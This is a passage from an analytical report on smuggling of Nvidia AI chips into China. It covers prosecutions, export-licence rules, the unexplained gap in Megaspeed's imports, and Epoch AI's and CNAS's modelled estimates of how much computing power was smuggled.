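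On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, the 74 would hold 592 chips. This is a small number compared with the American cases, but the B300 is much newer than the H100s in the Earthmade case. The Taiwanese charges also give the number of servers in the batch that allegedly entered China, which the US announcement in the Super Micro case does only for a few weeks of 2025.

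### Singapore prosecutes fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in buying servers. Each offence carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* that the four people also face money-laundering charges and that the servers "may have contained" restricted Nvidia chips.

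Prosecutors in Singapore can bring a fraud case without the court having to decide whether a shipment broke US law, but they must show that the buyer made a false statement. If the statement was about the servers' destination, they need to know where the servers went, which can be difficult for a transit country. In an investigation that includes the cloud company Megaspeed, the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering Singapore's market. The police wanted to know whether they had gone on from there, and much of the evidence was in other countries.

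Singapore says it got little help from the United States. Its police wanted information about Super Micro that they considered relevant to the investigation, and in July 2025 they asked US authorities to secure the company's cooperation. They repeated the request several times from September, but the ministry said in November 2026 that it had still received only limited information. Super Micro disputes the criticism. In a statement in The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, the company said that it had engaged with all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

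Whichever account is right, the dispute shows a weakness in enforcement, which is that no single police force could obtain all the evidence. The seller's records were in one country, the transit papers in a second and the servers possibly in a third or fourth.

### Malaysia's permits and the new US licences

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and have to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The chips were not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so while the ministry considered adding them, it relied on a catch-all clause that depends on what the exporter knows or suspects about how the buyer will use the goods.

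The rule came too late for the shipments in the Earthmade case, and a smuggler willing to lie to a US manufacturer is unlikely to apply for a Malaysian permit. But the rule gives officials grounds under Malaysian law to act when they discover an undeclared shipment. The disclosure requirement the trade minister announced in November 2026 could help them find more of these shipments, because they could check whether a data centre draws enough electricity for the chips it claims to have.

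The United States has moved its own check to an earlier stage by requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the new requirement to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

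Before the change, an exporter who named an ordinary Malaysian company as the buyer usually did not have to apply for a licence, so BIS had nothing to examine before the goods left. BIS can now ask who the company is and why it needs the chips. False end-user papers could still mislead it, because it will depend on many of the same documents that deceived sellers.

### Nvidia's replies

Since Hsu and Sun pleaded guilty, it is no longer tenable to say that there is no evidence of chip smuggling to China, as Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang did for years. Huang once argued that a Grace Blackwell system, a full rack of Nvidia's newer chips, weighs almost 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. But the goods in the prosecutions travelled as freight, for which weight is no great obstacle, and many were individual servers or older chips rather than full racks.

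Nvidia has more recently acknowledged that smuggling occurs. After Lui's arrest, the company called it "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically" and said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. It has also warned that diverted products would get no service, support or updates, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*. US rules forbid a company to service a product that it knows was exported illegally, so Nvidia has little choice about refusing repairs.

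Refusing support makes a diverted server less valuable, especially after a failure, but does not stop it from working. It may also make diversion harder to detect. A buyer in China who knows that Nvidia will refuse a repair has no reason to send in a serial number, so Nvidia loses a chance to learn where the chip is.

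## Comparing one buyer's purchases with its sites: Megaspeed

An analyst with enough data on one buyer can look for diverted chips before any indictment by comparing the buyer's total purchases with the chips at its sites. The best-documented example is Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 and rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Within three years it had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel of SemiAnalysis, names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer.

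### The missing 50,000

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's purchases with the hardware at its sites. It took the purchases from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which list at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with 136,000 GPUs (AI chips), imported between 2023 and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). For the sites, it used Nvidia's own inventory, which found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, as quoted by Epoch AI.

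136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

The difference is 37% of the imports. Epoch AI values it at about $1.7 billion and, assuming that 80% of the chips are B200s, estimates that it equals about 111,000 H100e.

The types of chip are less certain than the total. Bloomberg reported that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so an inventory of 86,000 must include more than 18,000 Blackwells. The reports could be consistent if Blackwells, which cost more, made up more than half of the imports by value but a smaller share by number.

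### Storage, other sites, errors or diversion

The simplest innocent explanation is that the chips were in storage. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stock in those warehouses matched the missing chips. Transit can explain only a small part of the gap, because most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, although one more batch came in November 2025.

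Megaspeed may have bought more chips than it had room for, which could explain why it would leave expensive chips in boxes for half a year. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the worldwide licence requirement was due to start. Some of the alleged Super Micro shipments to China took place in the same weeks, so the timing fits both stockpiling and diversion.

A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original packaging, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation. US officials feared that someone could ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

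The chips could also be at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Nvidia described Megaspeed's data centres to US officials differently from how Megaspeed described them publicly. If the missing chips were 40,000 B200s (2.09 kilowatts each) and 10,000 H100s (1.43 kilowatts each), they would need about 98 megawatts of IT power. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites, but rented space in several other companies' buildings would be much harder to spot. Nanos and colleagues have tracked a large Megaspeed build-out across Malaysia, though they could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud service to test it.

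Counting errors could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. A server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear in the import records twice, which would overstate the gap, and an analyst could misjudge how many GPUs a shipment contained. The customs figure is a minimum that covers only two countries, so including any chips shipped directly to a third would widen the gap. Nobody has published evidence of an error large enough to explain a gap of 50,000 chips.

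Diversion remains possible for some or all of them, and Epoch AI's smuggling model allows for anything between 0 and 50,000.

### The companies' accounts

Nvidia's answers became slightly more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. The 86,000 chips in the inventory are only 63% of the recorded imports, so Nvidia must have been either also counting warehouse stock, working from a lower import total, or using "substantially" loosely.

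By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed's imports continued. Besides the November batch, shipping records that Reuters reviewed show its Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte.

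Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

If Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent were in China, its purchases would have needed US licences from late 2023 wherever it installed the chips. In that case, the 86,000 chips Nvidia found would also be a problem.

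Megaspeed started as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, and that this company sold it in November 2023 to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who became chief executive. Four days later Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that people outside China own and run it.

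C4ADS was more cautious in September 2026. It found a network of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from or control a company, who "may have ties" to China, but it did not find that Megaspeed is Chinese.

The company's finances also raised questions, because it had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Reuters has since reported that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. These payments probably explain part of how Megaspeed funded its purchases. A large prepayment shows that Megaspeed depended on a Chinese customer, but not that it had a Chinese owner.

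### Singapore's investigation

Singapore police have been investigating since February 2025 whether several companies, including Megaspeed, declared a false destination for servers shipped to Malaysia. According to the Home Affairs Ministry's account of 12 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the police concluded in February that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. But they gave her a stern warning because they believed she had provided inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

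The ministry also says Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a check at the company. The New York Times had reported that US officials told Singapore about their concerns after the September 2024 visit. These accounts conflict unless the earlier warning never reached the ministry or the police.

### $13.3 billion of contracts and 240,000 chips

Two much larger figures appeared in late 2026, but neither can simply replace the $4.6 billion. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. According to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, these included equipment orders, deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. The total may count both a deposit and the order it secures, so it does not measure how much hardware Megaspeed received.

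One entry is a deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, or $48,000 per chip if each system is a 72-chip rack. Both entries amended an agreement to supply Apex with computing power from data centres outside China. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, and according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026), Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead, who finally used the equipment or whether the companies had the necessary export licences.

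In November 2026, the news site The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India.

The allegation implies a price of $31,250 per chip, which is close to the roughly $35,000 per chip that Earthmade paid for H100 servers. But the 50,000 missing chips do little to support it, because they seem to be mostly Blackwells, while the alleged 240,000 were H100s, H200s and some A100s. The alleged total also exceeds all of Megaspeed's recorded imports by more than 100,000 chips, so most or all of the alleged chips must have come through other companies or countries. The Information described rented computing power as a second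 route, and any rented chips in the total would not have entered China.

### A rack in Shanghai

The strongest physical evidence concerns a single rack. In November 2026 a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The filing gave the rack's serial number and placed it in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's account of how its reporters traced it:

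1. They entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which identified Gigabyte as the maker and gave a model name that matched a GB300 rack.
2. They asked Gigabyte who had bought it. Gigabyte refused to tell them.
3. Three days after Bloomberg published the story, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained all the export permits, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The customer had signed a contract that barred resale. Gigabyte did not name the customer but said it was not Megaspeed or any of the other firms that the US government had just blacklisted (Newsbricks, 2026). Gigabyte had sent the same customer a few small shipments after the rack, and said it did not know how the rack had reached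 Shanghai.

A loan filing is useful evidence because the lender has to know which machine it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay, and a borrower that invents collateral risks a fraud case. A serial number in the filing identifies one particular machine, which a model name can't do. The filing also gives a date, an owner and often an address. Because selling restricted chips is legal in China, a borrower may see little danger in listing them.

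This evidence is limited because a serial number identifies the first buyer and the present holder, but none of the companies in between. A borrower could also copy a number from a machine elsewhere, although Gigabyte's trace makes the account more credible. Filings cover only equipment that someone has pledged, and many are less precise. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 H200 servers without serial numbers, so outsiders cannot trace them the same way.

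Customs records may fill some of these gaps. In May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis", under a customs code for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for storage chassis but close to what Earthmade paid for H100 servers.

Several links connect the site to Megaspeed. A 2024 Megaspeed presentation to investors used a picture of the project to illustrate the company's largest data centre, and Shuoyao says it is a Megaspeed service provider. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that Huang controls Kezhan's majority owner. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and the rack's chips may never have been among Megaspeed's 136,000.

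The amounts are also small compared with the gap. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in Chinese central bank records of loans to companies linked to Huang. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 per chip, $270 million would buy about 8,000 chips, or 16% of the missing 50,000.

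### The Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The other six are Apex, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS will apply a presumption of refusal to licence applications to supply the seven companies. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products, which is not a finding that they had done so. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

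Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS had left out "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission therefore matters mainly for less powerful products. The listing makes licence refusals much more likely for advanced chips, which already needed a licence under the rule of 19 November.

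### The record that would settle it

The public evidence proves that Megaspeed's recorded imports exceeded Nvidia's inventory by about 50,000 chips in late 2025, and strongly suggests that one rack sold to a Malaysian buyer ended up in Shanghai. Three other claims are still allegations: that Megaspeed diverted chips, that it is Chinese in practice, and that its network moved 240,000 chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

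A list of the serial numbers of every server and rack shipped to Megaspeed would greatly help to explain the gap. Investigators could compare it with any serial numbers that Nvidia's teams recorded in data centres and warehouses, then look for the unmatched equipment. Nvidia may have given the Commerce Department part of the list after the May 2025 request, and the server builders should have the rest. Investigators would need an inventory from a known date, because equipment moves. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre unit has removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

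## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody knows how many smuggled chips went undetected, so researchers estimate the total with models that extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which has the most detailed model, estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

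The median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own chipmakers, so smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end.

Epoch AI makes two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The diversion estimate covers chips leaving the lawful supply chain and starts from indictments and news reports about chips that went missing outside China. The resale estimate covers chips reaching buyers in China and starts from the vendors who sell them there. Both use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

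### From alleged cases to a diversion estimate

Epoch AI found 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for about 111,000, together 89% of the total.

The model discounts the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that 80% of what they describe is accurate (90% interval 61–94%). It then divides by the detection rate, which is the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. The median detection rate is 25%. By hand, the sum is:

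282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

The model's own median is much lower, at 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The main reason is that it does not count the two big cases in full. For Super Micro it assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went to China, because the indictment alleges that most of the servers the pass-through company ordered at the defendants' direction did. For Megaspeed it uses the range of 0 to 50,000 chips. Taking the middle of both ranges gives:

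106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 = 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The remaining difference depends on how the model distributes probability within each range. The median of a simulation can differ from a calculation that uses the middle value of every input.

### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It considers drug smuggling a worse comparison. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the records and find earlier shipments they were too late to stop.

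The study's main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. The table shows how much the choice between these ranges matters, with the 80% accuracy discount applied throughout.

| Detection rate | All cases counted in full | Two largest cases at mid-range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million H100e | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
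| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The top and bottom of the last column are close to the model's limits of 1.6 million and 180,000, so uncertainty about detection could account for nearly all the spread in the diversion estimate. Both versions of the range start at 10%, so the inconsistency mainly affects the low estimates, because a maximum of 60% makes a small total less likely.

### Counting vendors

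The resale estimate uses a different formula:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor per year ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

The vendor counts come from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. It widens the interval to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a count.

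Sales per vendor are even less certain. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI's 95% interval is 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20, its model allows for a rate of up to 40,000 a year. The Financial Times reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

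Some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors (90% interval 57–96%) and scales up the total to include the rest.

For 2024, the middle of the ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors with 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

This estimate is probably too low, because a few large vendors raise the average well above what a typical vendor sells. If the volumes follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about 2,700 chips and the total is 247,000. Epoch AI's final median estimate for 2024, which also uses the diversion evidence, is 169,000.

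The model also requires an assumption about how closely vendors' sales rise and fall together. If each vendor's sales varied independently, high and low values would mostly cancel out and the range for the total would be too narrow, while giving all vendors the same sales would make it too wide. Epoch AI compromised by applying a shared shock to the whole market and also varying each vendor's sales individually.

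The resale estimate for both years combined has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper limit is high because some simulations have many vendors with very large sales.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000, more weight than the other estimate, which has a median of 700,000, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still 660,000, above the midpoint of 615,000, because the model averages individual draws from the two simulations rather than their medians.

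As a simplified example, suppose each method is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each method gives nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 1.1 million. A single draw of 2 million lifts the average above 1 million, whatever the other draw is.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because two draws are seldom both extreme. In the example, the chance of getting 2 million falls from one in three to one in nine. But the narrower interval is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors. If the same mistake affects both, averaging does not remove it, and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is too narrow.

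### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server builders or chipmakers and sending on part of what they receive.

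ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025, bringing the total to 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI compared both sets of results with its own. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
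| Chips, total | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the CNAS model's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, which has a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells.

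ChinaTalk also simplifies by counting each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, although an A100 is worth only about 0.32. Using the table's 103,000 H100e instead would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

The three estimates share sources and assumptions, so the overlap between their intervals is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about vendors and their sales from the CNAS model. Both also relied on the Super Micro charges and on the Financial Times' report that more than $1 billion of chips had reached China during the H20 ban. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

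Even Epoch AI's two estimates share evidence. Five cases, totaling about 9,200 H100e, appear in both. The Financial Times' $1 billion figure may also include servers from the Super Micro case, since the newspaper repeatedly named Super Micro as a maker of the servers on sale.

Online advertisements provide a rough check that doesn't depend on vendor interviews. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

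57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

That is close to a year of smuggling in the CNAS model, but Grunewald and Fist consider the listings an unreliable measure of volume. Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and large buyers are more likely to negotiate directly with suppliers. Only one of the websites gave stock figures, so the calculation extrapolates from a few sellers' claims to all the others.

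The agreement between two estimates of China's total computing power is also weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to a total of 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, and a colleague's separate estimate, based on the computing needs of Chinese AI models, was nearly the same. Smuggled chips make up only 16% of that total, and without them it would be about 2.35 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

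### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

Customs records offer evidence that does not depend on vendors or prosecutors. When one country sells goods to another, both countries' customs offices should record the trade. Comparing the two sets of records, known as mirror trade statistics, can reveal shipments that one side missed or that someone declared falsely.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

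Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. An exporter who has promised a US supplier to keep servers in Malaysia has good reason not to declare them as servers bound for China. The Chinese importer has less reason to disguise them, because selling the chips is legal there. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that someone had falsely declared as electrical components and planned to send on to another Asian country, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

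There are also innocent explanations:

- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include them and export values usually do not. But even if they added 10%, they would explain only about $60 million of the gap.
- **Indirect routes.** Malaysia may record a server's first stop, such as Singapore or Hong Kong, as its destination, while China records where it was made. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that trade through Hong Kong used to make US imports from China look larger than China's reported exports.
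- **Goods in transit.** Servers that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports.
- **Ordinary servers.** Customs codes for servers also cover machines without AI chips, and Malaysia makes many servers lawfully. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.
- **Different codes.** The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently without anyone having lied.

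China's figure for server imports from Malaysia is more than six times Malaysia's figure for the same exports. Some mismatch between trading partners' records is normal, but this one is unusually large. From 2010 to 2019, US records of imports from China exceeded China's records of the same exports by about 14% on average, according to CFR. The comparison is imperfect, because errors tend to be larger for one type of product than for all trade between two countries.

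Malaysia received enough servers to supply the missing trade. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, equal to 58% of the missing trade over two years. However, most of the servers may have stayed in Malaysian data centres.

If the whole gap consisted of H100 servers at the price Earthmade paid, about $35,000 per chip, it would represent about 91,000 H100e. With the chip mix and prices Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, because Blackwells offer more computing power per dollar. But Epoch AI notes that grey-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. If Chinese importers declared those prices, the number of chips would be a third to a half lower.

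Even 180,000 H100e is 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. The gap is consistent with that estimate, but also with a much smaller total if most chips went through Malaysia. Unit prices would help narrow the range, since an eight-chip AI server costs far more than an ordinary one. Analysts could also check whether Malaysia recorded a matching rise in component exports to China or server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong.

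### Double counting, unproved charges and vendors' stories

Epoch AI averages its diversion and resale estimates instead of adding them, so chips counted in both do not inflate the result. Double counting within each estimate is a more serious problem. In the resale estimate, a large vendor may sell to a smaller one, so that both report the same chips, and Epoch AI describes no deduction for this. The risk is smaller in the diversion estimate, because Epoch AI believes that Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case are different companies, and the other ten cases are too small to matter much.

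The lack of proof is a stronger objection. When Epoch AI published its study, it could cite a plea deal for just 1,776 of the 157,000 chips. Suppose an analyst accepts only the $510 million in the Super Micro case, or about 29,000 H100e, assumes that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and keeps the ten smaller cases. The same discount and detection rate then give:

(29,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 190,000 H100e

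This reading is harsh, since it ignores the indictment's allegation that most of the servers went to China. But it shows that one can reach a total below 290,000 without rejecting the whole method. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000, although its model gives a probability of slightly more than 5% that it is lower.

Estimates based on the journalists' samples could be too high or too low. The Wall Street Journal spoke to 25 of more than 70 distributors and the New York Times to 11 of nearly 100 shops, and few of the vendors' claims about sales are easy to check. Vendors may exaggerate to attract customers, or advertise chips they have yet to find. The largest vendors may also avoid reporters, and missing one that handles 12,000 chips a year would omit as many chips as missing almost eight typical vendors.

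Epoch AI's quarterly figures add no evidence beyond the annual estimate. For 2024, Epoch split the annual estimate across quarters in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady rise over that year therefore results from assuming that smuggling followed production.

### What later evidence would change

Newly reported cases should not automatically raise the diversion estimate. With a fixed detection rate, each newly reported H100e would add 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 H100e. But Epoch AI already assumes that three-quarters of diversion is undetected, so some new cases from 2024 and 2025 should appear without changing the total. Their discovery also means that the detection rate was higher than it seemed. The Earthmade case, with perhaps 8,500 H100s, is the kind of case the assumed undetected share already covers,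 and part of it dates from 2023, before the period the database covers.

Finding Megaspeed's missing chips would change the estimate much more. The mid-range figure of 610,000 H100e would fall to about 435,000 if all of those chips had stayed outside China, and rise to about 790,000 if they had all reached it. Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 makes the Super Micro allegations more credible, but published accounts of the plea do not include the number of servers that arrived.

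Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an unverified allegation that a network moved 240,000 chips. If true, it would have the largest effect on the estimate. Multiplying the 240,000 chips by 3.2 would add 770,000 H100e. A more cautious analyst could keep Epoch AI's median of 660,000 and conclude that investigators and journalists had already uncovered more than half of the smuggling. Either way, totals near the bottom of the interval would become much less plausible.

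Seizures are harder to use, because the chips did not reach their destination and do not belong in the count, but they provide some evidence about detection. Malaysian officials linked the October shipment to a group behind five attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers, Associated Press reported. This fits Epoch AI's view that one discovery can reveal others. Searches of trade records for chip names find very little. C4ADS (2026) identified $13.4 million of shipments this way, about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap.

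Epoch AI gave no figure for 2026. It attributed part of the rise from 2024 to 2025 to the H20 ban, and noted that looser US rules and the disruption of several large operations could reduce smuggling. The Rakyat Post reported that, after the new US licence requirements of November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause came too late to affect most of 2026.

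The total computing power of smuggled chips could have grown in 2026 even if their number did not. If smugglers again moved 280,000 chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, but all of them were Blackwells, the annual total would rise from 480,000 to about 700,000 H100e. Past forecasts are a reason for caution. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate for that year was 11 times that number.

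## Explaining the chips that cannot be located

The best public dataset gives no location for about half of the world's installed AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centres covered 46% of deployed capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

A rough extrapolation gives the size of the gap. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total was about 42 million by 3 December 2026. Allowing a quarter for installation, the chips in service are those sold by early September, or about 34 million H100e:

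34 million × 0.46 ≈ 16 million H100e with an address

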